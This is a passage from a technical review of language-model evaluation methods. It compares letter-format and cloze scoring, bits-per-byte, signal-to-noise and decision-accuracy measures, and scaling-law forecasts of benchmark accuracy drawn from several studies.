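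*Models Know Models Best* proposes choosing the format separately for each question. The researchers ran a model in both formats on training questions and labelled each question with the format that worked better, leaving out unclear cases. They then trained a small classifier to predict the label for new questions. Compared with using each model's better single format, following the classifier raised average accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. It lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MMLU, where only three of the 22 models did at least as well as with their better single format. A classifier trained on human judgements of which format suited a question did much worse, lowering accuracy by 7.9 points on MMLU and 17.0 on OpenBookQA.

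These gains may be misleading. The researchers say the classifier receives the question, the options and "the index of the answer". If this is the correct answer's position, the classifier can learn when the letter a model tends to choose is right. Suppose a model always answers A on PIQA, which has two options. Using letters when A is correct and cloze ranking otherwise would give the model 100% on about half the questions and its cloze accuracy on the rest.

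The published scores fit this explanation closely. Llama 3.2 1B scored 76.7% on PIQA in its better format, so the trick would give it 50 + 0.5 × 76.7, or about 88.4%, which is the score it got with the classifier. The same calculation for HellaSwag, which has four options, gives 72.1%, and the reported score is 71.8%. The match doesn't prove that the classifier worked this way, but showing that the method measures models better would require a test without the answer's position.

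### Reporting the better of two scores

OLMES instead takes the higher of a model's multiple-choice and cloze scores on a whole benchmark. A weak model therefore doesn't score at chance just because it can't answer with letters, and a strong model isn't limited by cloze ranking. Some of Gu and colleagues' MMLU results show how the change of format affects a scaling curve.

| Model | Letter format | Cloze ranking | OLMES score |
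|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 25.4% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 51.1% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8% | 60.7% | 79.8% |

The OLMES score uses cloze ranking for the first three models and the letter format for the rest. Between OLMo-7B and OLMo-7B-0424, the cloze score rises by only 1.9 points, so most of the jump in the OLMES score comes from the change of format. On a single training run, the same switch would make the curve suddenly steeper where letter accuracy overtakes cloze accuracy, even if the model's knowledge were growing steadily. A forecast fitted to the points before the switch would underestimate the later scores, because the earlier points measure only cloze accuracy.

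Taking the higher score also adds a small upward bias when the two are close, because it favors the score that benefited more from luck. On BoolQ, Pythia-1B scored 56.8% with letters and 56.6% under cloze ranking, so the letter score is its official one, even though its letter accuracy is close to chance on the other nine benchmarks. Plotting the two formats as separate lines avoids both problems.

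### Letting the model write its answer

Cloze ranking and bits-per-byte hide the options from the model, but they still score text that the model didn't write. Generated answers are closer to ordinary use, where people ask questions without supplying four possible answers. They also remove most of the benefit of guessing, so a model with no relevant knowledge scores close to 0% instead of 25%.

Grading by exact match works for a name or a whole number but rejects correct paraphrases. Raman and colleagues use more flexible rules, rounding the reference number to as many significant figures as the model gives and using algebra software to check whether two formulas are equivalent. Such rules can't grade every answer. For example, one law question asks whether a court should look to state or federal law, and the options also give reasons, so a program would have to judge the reasoning as well.

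Raman and colleagues used these rules to measure how much models gain from seeing the options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, letting them reason in writing before they answered. If a model answers a share F of the questions correctly without options and guesses on the rest when shown k options, its expected accuracy with options is F + (1 − F)/k. Raman and colleagues call any accuracy above this level "exploitation". For example, a model that scores 60% without options should score 70% with four, so a score of 82% would mean 12 points of exploitation.

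Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score considerably higher on multiple choice than their written-answer accuracy predicted. When models saw the options only after reasoning, multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to written-answer accuracy. These results come mostly from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, so they don't show that small base models use the options in the same way.

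A second language model can grade answers that simple rules can't. Myrzakhan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the written answer and the correct option. They checked 100 of its grades by hand and found fewer than 5% wrong. Chandak and colleagues call this kind of grading answer matching. It doesn't require knowledge of the subject, because the grader only has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

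One test of answer matching used problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check reliably. Qwen2.5-7B's responses were graded in several ways, and each method's agreement with the program was measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Matching responses to a reference answer reached 0.97, even with a 1.7-billion-parameter grader. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.72 when it judged answers without the reference. Ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26 and cloze ranking 0.07.

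The striking figure for cloze ranking comes from MATH, an unfavourable test because its problems take several steps and cloze ranking doesn't let the model work through them. The result provides little evidence about factual questions, or about whether cloze scores averaged over a benchmark put models in the right order. Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to agreement on individual questions. When the model judged each option separately as true or false, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but agreement with the program was only 0.43.

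For questions with answers in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues compared model graders with human graders. Two people independently graded about 800 responses each for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Recent models given the reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. On the GPQA questions suitable for written answers, accuracy was more than 20% lower without the options, and the models ranked in a different order. Evaluating models by matching their answers to the reference cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they could see the options.

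The method needs questions with only one correct answer, though that answer can be worded in different ways. DeepSeek-V3 classified about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions as answerable without options. In a sample of 800 of these, both human graders accepted only 493 as specific enough and having a single answer. The filter also kept a larger share of science and engineering questions, whose answers are often numbers, so part of any change in a model's score may come from the new mix of subjects. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving vague replies or several answers at once.

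Grading errors matter most for weak models. If a grader is wrong 5% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, a model with a true accuracy of 60% appears to score 59%, but one with a true accuracy of 2% appears to score 6.8%. Most of the weaker model's apparent successes would be grading errors.

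## How much smoother the curves become in experiments

No format gives a perfectly smooth curve, because benchmarks have a limited number of questions, training runs with the same recipe produce slightly different models, and a model's score moves up and down between checkpoints. Changing the format or the metric helps if it makes real differences between models larger relative to the noise from these sources.

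### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its creators could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For accuracy, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

At 25% accuracy, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points for MMLU's 14,042 questions and about 2.5 points for ARC-Challenge's 1,172. A score of 25.6% on MMLU is therefore indistinguishable from guessing. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions. *Olmo 3* switched from 1,000-question samples of some benchmarks, which have a margin of about 2.7 points at this accuracy, to the full sets where possible.

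The margin of error for the gap between two models can be larger or smaller than the margin for a single model's score. On MMLU, it is about 1 point if both models guess independently. But models that have learned something tend to find the same questions easy, so much of the sampling error affects both scores equally and cancels out.

### Ten models that differ only in their seed

The formula doesn't cover variation between training runs, which developers can only measure by training the same model several times. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of seven billion parameters, built like Llama 2, on 210 billion tokens each. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Each run produced 21 checkpoints.

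On MMLU, the standard deviation across the ten models, averaged over the checkpoints, was 0.57 points with letters and 0.22 points under cloze ranking. If each model's correct answers were independent of the others', both figures would be about 0.4. The cloze figure is lower, presumably because models trained on the same text get many of the same questions right. The letter figure is higher, as expected if models trained with different seeds favored different letters.

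These figures give rough thresholds for a developer who trains one model on each of two recipes. Seed differences alone would produce a gap of more than 1.6 points with letters, or more than 0.6 points under cloze ranking, only about one time in 20. The true thresholds are probably higher, because changing the order of the training data also changes the scores and all ten runs used the same order.

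Using fewer questions makes scores vary more between seeds. Madaan and colleagues also scored their models on published sets of 100 questions, each chosen to represent a whole benchmark. On HellaSwag, going from the full 10,042 questions to 100 raised the spread between seeds from 0.21 points to more than 2. These small sets can estimate a finished model's score reasonably well, but they are poorly suited to choosing between similar training recipes.

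### Separating the format from the metric

The same ten models provide the clearest test of whether the format or the metric smooths the MMLU curve. Madaan and colleagues scored each checkpoint in both formats and recorded accuracy and a probability in each. They measured smoothness by monotonicity, the rank correlation between a model's 21 scores and a sequence that always improves. A monotonicity of 1 means every checkpoint scores better than all earlier ones, and 0 means there is no trend.

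| MMLU score | Monotonicity | Mean at the last checkpoint | Standard deviation between seeds at the last checkpoint | Mean divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter format, accuracy | 0.09 | 25.86% | 0.49 points | 52 |
| Letter format, probability | 0.15 | 0.2511 | 0.0007 | 348 |
| Cloze ranking, accuracy | 0.95 | 37.47% | 0.12 points | 303 |
| Cloze ranking, probability | 0.96 | 0.2698 | 0.0004 | 678 |

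Ignoring ties, a monotonicity of 0.09 means that the later of two checkpoints had the higher score in about 55% of pairs, which is close to chance. At 0.95, it had the higher score in about 97% of pairs. Almost all of the improvement for these models came from the format, since changing it while keeping accuracy as the metric raised monotonicity by 0.86, while changing the metric and keeping the letters raised it by only 0.06.

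The test has limits. Monotonicity under cloze ranking was already so high that a continuous metric could hardly improve it. The probability also isn't bits-per-byte (BPB). It averages about one quarter on four-option questions and one half on two-option questions, so it is evidently a share of the total across all the options, which means the distractors still affect it. The models also never scored above chance when answering with letters, so the comparison applies only to the period before a model learns to answer that way.

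Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the same data for longer. At around 800 billion tokens, its letter score jumped and overtook its cloze score. The jump appeared in the probability as well as in accuracy, so here too the continuous metric did not smooth the letter-format curve.

A smooth cloze curve is useful mainly if it is related to the letter score that developers eventually report. Across 70 models, the correlation between the two MMLU scores was 0.92, so Madaan and colleagues recommend cloze ranking for small experiments on training data. This is encouraging but not decisive, because the models ranged from half a billion to more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better in any format. Two recipes at the same size might differ by a point or two, and a correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence that both formats would favour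 the same one.

The continuous metric often made more difference on other benchmarks. Monotonicity rose from 0.56 to 0.90 on COPA, a set of 100 questions about causes and effects, and from 0.66 to 0.81 on Social IQa. For tasks where the model writes its answer, the continuous metric was the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer, which is close to BPB. It raised monotonicity from 0.79 to 0.98 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

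### Why a small spread is not enough

Madaan and colleagues call the last column of the table a signal-to-noise ratio. It is a poor guide to whether a score is useful because it counts the whole score as signal, including the 25% expected from guessing. Ten models that guessed at random on MMLU would average 25% with a standard deviation of about 0.37 points, for a ratio of 68, which is higher than the 52 the real models got with letters. The ratio is also higher for the letter probability (348) than for cloze accuracy (303), although the letter probability barely changed with training and cloze accuracy rose steadily.

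A more useful ratio compares the noise with the differences between models. Heineman and colleagues, who criticise the earlier ratio on these grounds, define three quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one model

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

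Suppose 25 models score between 30% and 36%, with a mean of 33%, and the last checkpoints of a typical run have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is the range divided by the mean, 6/33, or 0.18. The noise is the standard deviation divided by the mean, 0.5/33, or 0.015, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 12. Dividing by the mean lets evaluators compare accuracy with BPB, which has different units.

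Equally good models can still produce a ratio above 1. If the scores of 25 such models differed only by chance, varying as much as one model's checkpoints do, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would typically be about four times the noise. A ratio of around 4 is therefore little evidence that the benchmark can separate the models.

Comparing checkpoints from one training run can substitute for repeating the run, and it takes less compute. Scores can vary a lot between checkpoints. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge covered a range of 1.7 points. To test whether checkpoints are a good substitute, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models of this size with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the final checkpoints also varied more between starting weights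 (R² of 0.82) and between data orders (R² of 0.86).

Adding questions doesn't remove this kind of noise. Heineman and colleagues used a language model to generate a benchmark of about 30,000 questions, and scores on it fluctuated more between checkpoints than scores on just 300 questions from ARC-Easy. Large samples reduce the error from the choice of questions, but a slight shift in a model's tendencies during training can change its answers to many questions at once.

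### Comparing bits-per-byte with the usual scores

Heineman and colleagues evaluated 465 models on 30 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and code. They wanted to know whether a better signal-to-noise ratio leads to better decisions, so they also measured decision accuracy. For this they used models that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues had released with *DataDecide* (2025), the same collection of 25 training recipes that Truong and colleagues later used. If B is the benchmark score, s_a and s_b are small models trained on recipes a and b, and m_a and m_b are large models trained on the same recipes, a decision is correct when

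B(s_a) − B(s_b) has the same sign as B(m_a) − B(m_b)

Decision accuracy is the percentage of correct decisions, here out of 300 pairs.

The signal-to-noise ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while signal or noise alone explained little. The 63% may be somewhat inflated, because Heineman and colleagues compared more than 20 definitions of signal and chose the one that correlated best with decision accuracy. But several other simple definitions did almost as well, so the finding doesn't depend on that choice.

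They then replaced each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy, with BPB on the correct answer. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio for 1B-parameter models, the decision accuracy when using 150M-parameter models to predict the ranking of 1B-parameter models, and the relative error in predicting OLMo 2 13B's score from small models. Each cell gives the figure for the usual score first, then the figure for BPB.

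| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89.0% → 92.0% | 4.3% → 0.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 → 44.8 | 83.3% → 95.0% | 9.7% → 2.1% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3% → 95.3% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 → 48.0 | 55.0% → 80.0% | 0.4% → 1.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 → 41.9 | 68.7% → 65.7% | 3.6% → 5.9% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 → 64.8 | 47.7% → 62.3% | 5.1% → 6.6% |
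| Jeopardy | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82.0% → 83.0% | 3.5% → 18.6% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0% → 76.7% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |

BPB improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks and reduced prediction error on 73%. It led to only nine more correct decisions out of 300 on MMLU, compared with 63 more on HellaSwag. The largest gains were mostly on mathematics and code.

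A higher signal-to-noise ratio didn't always lead to better decisions. On CommonsenseQA, BPB raised the ratio almost eightfold, but decision accuracy fell slightly. BoolQ has one of the highest signal-to-noise ratios under BPB, yet the small models got more than a third of the pairs wrong. On HellaSwag, the ratio rose only a little, but decision accuracy rose by 21 points. The ratio measures whether the differences between models at one size are repeatable, not whether the same recipe will still be ahead at a larger size.

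Prediction error rose sharply on SQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage, and on Jeopardy, a set of quiz-show questions. This is partly because the errors are relative. Judging by the published errors, the 13-billion-parameter model scored only about 0.15 BPB on SQuAD, so a miss of 0.05 is an error of about 33%. On MMLU, where the model scored about 0.75 BPB, the same miss would be an error of about 7%.

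The ratio also depends on model size. With the usual scores, it fell on Social IQa from 8.7 for models the size of OLMo 2 1B to 2.0 for models the size of OLMo 2 32B. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, it rose from only 0.9 at the smallest size to 4.5 at seven billion parameters. A benchmark that separates small models well may therefore be nearly useless for large ones, and vice versa.

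### Two cheaper ways to reduce noise

Heineman and colleagues also tried reducing noise without changing the metric, for example by averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints. With BPB, this raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%, but it made almost no difference on MMLU, where BPB was already steady. Averaging requires no extra training, and it also helps developers who stop a run early to predict which recipe would have done best.

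The other method drops noisy parts of a benchmark. The 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios gave a better overall ratio than all 57, and decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points, about as much as it did when BPB replaced accuracy. Heineman and colleagues suggest that the questions in noisy subjects may be badly written. Ten of the 20 subjects in which earlier researchers had found errors in at least 5% of questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but this is weak evidence because about seven would be there by chance. Dropping subjects also changes what the benchmark covers, which matters if a recipe is meant to improve performance on one of the dropped subjects.

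### What the accuracy baseline was

The MMLU comparison would mean something different if the usual score were letter accuracy. Heineman and colleagues ran multiple-choice benchmarks in both formats and don't say which one the MMLU baseline uses, but their numbers suggest cloze ranking. A separate table gives the error in predicting the 13-billion-parameter model's MMLU score as 1.68 points, or 3.28% of the true score, so the true score is about 51%. *Olmo 3* reports that the smaller OLMo 2 7B already scores between 53% and 73% with letters, depending on the group of subjects. Small models guessing letters also couldn't have ranked 89% of the recipe pairs correctly.

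The rise from 89% to 92% therefore shows the effect of changing the metric once the options have been removed from the prompt. This fits the results from the ten seven-billion-parameter models, in which cloze accuracy on MMLU was already steady. Switching from letter answers to BPB would bring a much larger improvement, but most of it would come from the change of format. BPB added much more on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge.

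### Predicting accuracy instead of bits-per-byte

The formula for decision accuracy uses the same score, B, for the small and the large models. The BPB results therefore show that a small model's BPB predicts a large model's BPB, but they don't show that it predicts which large model will answer more questions correctly, which is usually what a developer wants to know. The prediction errors, such as the 0.4% error on MMLU, are also errors in BPB, not in accuracy.

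Magnusson and colleagues trained every data recipe at every size with three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. The recipes include well-known web collections, mixtures of them, and versions with different filters. The target was always cloze accuracy at one billion parameters, averaged over three complete runs. A single run was not reliable enough, since the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points on most tasks for some recipes.

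Ranking the recipes by accuracy at 150 million parameters, which takes about 2% of the target model's training compute, led to correct decisions about 80% of the time on average over ten benchmarks. The compute needed varied widely between tasks. ARC-Easy gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, while rankings on BoolQ were no better than chance until the models were as large as the target. Extrapolating from several sizes, with eight versions of a scaling law, worked no better than ranking recipes at a single size.

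Magnusson and colleagues then replaced the small models' accuracy with four continuous scores: the probability of the correct answer, the total probability of all the options, the correct answer's share of that total, and its margin over the most probable wrong option, all adjusted for length in characters. The first is related to BPB, but it averages probabilities, while BPB averages their logarithms. A very improbable answer can therefore raise BPB a lot but has little effect on the average probability.

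For most small models, the probability of the correct answer predicted large-model accuracy at least as well as small-model accuracy did, and it was clearly better on five of the ten tasks. With continuous scores, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks at 0.01% of the target compute. This is direct evidence that likelihoods from very small models can help researchers choose recipes that lead to higher accuracy.

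The advantage disappeared as the small models approached the target size. Over the last tenfold increase in compute, accuracy tended to become a better guide than the probability of the correct answer, which sometimes got worse with more compute. The two continuous scores that penalise probability on wrong answers behaved like accuracy. So a score that ignores the wrong answers is a good early guide, but one that compares the options becomes more informative once a model is good enough to distinguish them.

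The total probability of all the options worked about as well as the probability of the correct one. This is surprising, since three quarters of the options on most of these tasks are wrong. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much text about the subject the model was trained on, which would make wrong but relevant answers more probable too.

The mathematics results cast doubt on the large gains in the earlier table. When Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer to predict accuracy, decision accuracy rose from about chance to 80% on code but stayed near chance on two mathematics benchmarks. On those two, it exceeded 80% only when the target was also the probability of the correct answer. The improvement on GSM8K from 46.0% to 76.7% therefore shows that the ranking by BPB is stable across sizes, but not that it identifies the recipe whose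 models will solve more problems. The test by Magnusson and colleagues is also inconclusive, because models with one billion parameters solve so few of these problems that the target ranking by accuracy may be mostly noise.

### How the Olmo 3 team used bits-per-byte

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that develops the Olmo models, uses BPB for its own decisions. In the *Olmo 3* report, the set of benchmarks scored by BPB for small experiments is called Base Easy. To decide how much of each kind of text to include, the team:

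1. trained many models with 30 million parameters on three billion tokens each, with a different mixture for every model and about five models for every source of text in the mixture;
2. measured each model's BPB on every Base Easy task and fitted a regression for each task that predicts BPB from the mixture;
3. searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average BPB, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

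With 24 web topics, for example, the first step would take about 120 models. Cloze accuracy might also work on some benchmarks, but a regression needs scores that respond to small changes in the mixture, as BPB does.

The team used the signal-to-noise method to decide which benchmarks to keep, measuring noise across the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B. It removed BoolQ because models tended to alternate between giving mostly one answer and mostly the other. It also excluded a noisy code benchmark from the average, where its noise would have hidden changes in the other scores, but still tracked it separately.

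The step from these experiments to the final model is far larger than any researchers have checked. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about two million times as much compute as one of the 30-million-parameter models. Magnusson and colleagues tested predictions only up to one billion parameters. The Olmo 3 team reports that its mixture gave better benchmark results than the natural proportions of the sources, which suggests that the method helped. That result doesn't show that the mixture with the lowest BPB at 30 million parameters also gave the highest accuracy at 32 billion.

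Most of the evidence for BPB in small experiments, including the signal-to-noise study and *DataDecide*, comes from this one institute, and the studies share many models and benchmarks. A separate group led by researchers at Meta compared letters and cloze ranking on ten identical runs, using its own models and training data.

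## Predicting a larger model's accuracy from bits-per-byte

Bhagia and colleagues forecast a large model's accuracy in two steps. They predict the model's BPB on the correct answers from its size and training data, then convert that BPB into accuracy under cloze ranking. Their forecasts came within a point of the measured scores on MMLU but were more than 10 points too low on ARC-Challenge.

### The two formulas

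To predict BPB, Bhagia and colleagues use the power law for loss described earlier, BPB = A/N^α + B/D^β + E. To convert BPB into accuracy, they use an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k × (BPB − L0))) + b

Each benchmark has its own fitted values for all the constants. L0 is the BPB at which accuracy changes fastest, and k sets how steep the curve is there. On MMLU, a is −0.74 and b is 1.00, so accuracy runs from 26%, which is close to chance, at very high BPB to nearly 100% at very low BPB.

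Meta had used a similar method earlier in 2024 for Llama 3. According to Bhagia and colleagues, Meta's forecast covered only ARC-Challenge and used only models with the most efficient balance between size and training data. Developers now often train models on far more text than this balance requires, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Bhagia and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for models trained this way.

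The prediction used 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models with the same data mixture, a 7B model trained on about four trillion tokens and a 13B model trained on five trillion. Training all 16 small models took 5.2 × 10^21 operations, which is 3.2% of the compute for the 7B model, 1.3% of that for the 13B model, and just under 1% of the two combined.

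The BPB formula is fitted to only 16 data points per benchmark, one for each finished small model. The accuracy curve is fitted to about 1,400, because every checkpoint has both a BPB and an accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial point with a BPB of 0 and an accuracy of 100%, since the small models provide little information about the top of the curve.

### The MMLU forecast

With the fitted constants, the MMLU curve is

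accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83 × (BPB − 0.62)))

A BPB of 0.793 gives a forecast of 48.4% accuracy for the 7B model, which scored 49.0%. For the 13B model, the forecast was 51.3% and the score was 51.6%. The largest of the small models scored only about 35%, so the forecasts extended the curve well beyond the data.

The published constants don't reproduce the paper's BPB forecast, because the paper gives the exponents to only two decimal places, which is too coarse when they are applied to numbers in the billions and trillions. The rounded formula predicts a BPB of about 0.75 for the 7B model, which converts to an accuracy of 51.5%.

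The results for all eight benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | 7B predicted | 7B measured | 13B predicted | 13B measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% |
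| ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% |

The average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. The two models' actual scores differ by less than 3 points on every benchmark, so most of the errors outside the top four rows are larger than the gap between the models.

### How the errors combine

On ARC-Challenge, both steps made the predicted accuracy too low. The predicted BPB for the 7B model was 7.0% too high. The accuracy curve was too low even at the model's true BPB, where it gives about 57.2% instead of the measured 61.9%. The curve therefore accounts for 4.7 points of the error and the BPB forecast for the other 5.7. For the 13B model, the curve accounts for 3.5 points and the BPB forecast for 7.6.

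Errors in the two steps can also partly cancel. On Social IQa, the accuracy curve would have overestimated the 7B model's accuracy by about 2.8 points, but the BPB forecast was too high and lowered the predicted accuracy by about 4 points, so the final forecast was off by only 1.2 points.

The effect of a BPB error on predicted accuracy depends on the slope of the accuracy curve. Near the forecasts for the 7B model, an error of 0.01 BPB changes predicted accuracy by about 0.4 points on CommonsenseQA, 0.75 on MMLU and 1.6 on HellaSwag. This is why the CommonsenseQA forecast missed by only 3.1 points although its BPB was off by 11.7%. An 11.7% BPB error would have made the HellaSwag forecast useless, but its BPB was off by only 0.3%.

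Bhagia and colleagues suggest that developers can spot unreliable benchmarks in advance by measuring how much BPB varies between the last checkpoints of a small model. Across ten benchmarks, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the accuracy curve for the 7B model. But the correlation depends heavily on WinoGrande, which they excluded from the main forecasts. Without WinoGrande, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.33.

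### Alternatives to the loss on the correct answer

The best predictor of accuracy varied by benchmark. Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy from the loss on C4, a collection of general web text, instead of the BPB of the correct answer. For the 7B model, this reduced the relative error from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge and from 9.4% to 1.2% on ARC-Easy, but raised it from 1.3% to 2.2% on MMLU. For the 13B model, the MMLU error rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

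General text has an advantage here because its loss is easier to extrapolate. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) predicted the final loss of a 2.8-trillion-parameter Microsoft model to within 0.3%. They used the first three checkpoints of that model's training run and a set of much smaller models, the largest of which used about 1/130 of the compute. By comparison, Bhagia and colleagues' BPB forecasts were off by an average of 5.2% for the 7B model and 6.6% for the 13B model.

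Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that includes the wrong answers, which should be more informative because accuracy depends on them. It did predict accuracy slightly better when they used the large models' true loss values. But forecasting this loss from small models led to errors of 18.3% and 20.2% on MMLU, so unpredictable distractors remain a problem even when the loss includes them. One reason for the large errors is that the loss varies so little. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy, so a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in accuracy.

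Bhagia and colleagues chose the correct answer's BPB from these options because it worked best on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. They compared the options on the same two large models that they used to test the method, so the small MMLU errors probably somewhat understate the error to expect on other models. A fairer test would apply the chosen method to a new family of models.

The forecast also needs enough small models. When Bhagia and colleagues used only the models that took the least compute, 0.1% of the 7B model's compute in total, the relative error in predicted MMLU accuracy rose to about 12%, or 6 percentage points. Adding larger models reduced the error more than training small ones for longer did.

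### Why the forecasts leave out the letter format

All 16 small models scored at chance with letters, so they couldn't show how letter accuracy rises as BPB falls. Bhagia and colleagues tried using early checkpoints of the two large models instead. In both, letter accuracy stayed at chance at first, then rose rapidly, then grew slowly. The rapid rise came at the same point on every benchmark, around step 70,000 for the 7B model (about 290 billion tokens) and step 20,000 for the 13B model (about 170 billion tokens). The shared timing is further evidence that the models were learning a general skill of answering with letters, not the content of each benchmark.

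No S-curve could fit all three phases, so Bhagia and colleagues fitted the curve only to checkpoints from the period of slow growth. Their forecasts of final MMLU letter accuracy were within 0.4 points, but a developer would have to train the 7B model about halfway, or the 13B model a quarter of the way, before making them. The two models also needed separate curves because they had different letter accuracies at the same BPB, so BPB doesn't determine letter accuracy even when the training data are the same.

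### Forecasting an average over many benchmarks

Averages are easier to predict than individual scores because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested this with 104 models trained on three collections of web text. They predicted the average share of wrong answers on 17 tasks from the loss L on C4:

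error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants. They fitted the formula to six small models and predicted the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took 20 times as much compute as the six together. The predicted average was off by 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.94%, depending on the training data. These are relative errors, so a 2.94% error on an error rate of 40% would be about 1.2 points.

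Forecasts for single benchmarks were much worse. Errors on the four benchmarks that Gadre and colleagues list ranged from 1.9% to 82%, and the three HellaSwag forecasts were off by 26%, 80% and 82%. A developer who can forecast average performance accurately may therefore still be unable to predict performance on the benchmark that matters for a decision.

The error of 0.05% was also partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest of the six small models, the error rose to 10.64%. They also chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance, which excluded MMLU.

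On the full set of 46 tasks, Lourie and colleagues found predictable improvement only 39% of the time, so the average can be predictable even when many individual curves are irregular. Many laws of this kind would therefore fail to extrapolate. But the 39% isn't a success rate for the two-step method. Lourie and colleagues looked for a nearly straight line between the score and a simple function of the loss on general text, and counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, whereas Bhagia and colleagues fit an S-curve to the loss on the answers themselves.

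Measuring loss on general text also requires choosing the text, and that choice can change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another web collection. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same HellaSwag curve. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text reversed which group looked better. Answer BPB doesn't require this choice because it is measured on the benchmark's own text.

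This problem arises mainly when models have different training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have similar abilities, whatever their size, design or tokenizer. A developer can therefore trust a forecast for a larger version of one recipe more than a comparison of several recipes by loss.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

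Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that developers should skip the loss altogether. Their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

where C is training compute, A and α are positive constants, and Q is accuracy after a correction for guessing:

Q = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Q is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect model. Suppose a model scores 40% on a four-option benchmark, so Q is 0.2, and each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q. Accuracy then rises from 40% to 59%, 75% and 86% over three such increases. The formula can also produce an S-shaped curve, where accuracy improves slowly near chance, faster in the middle and slowly again near the top.

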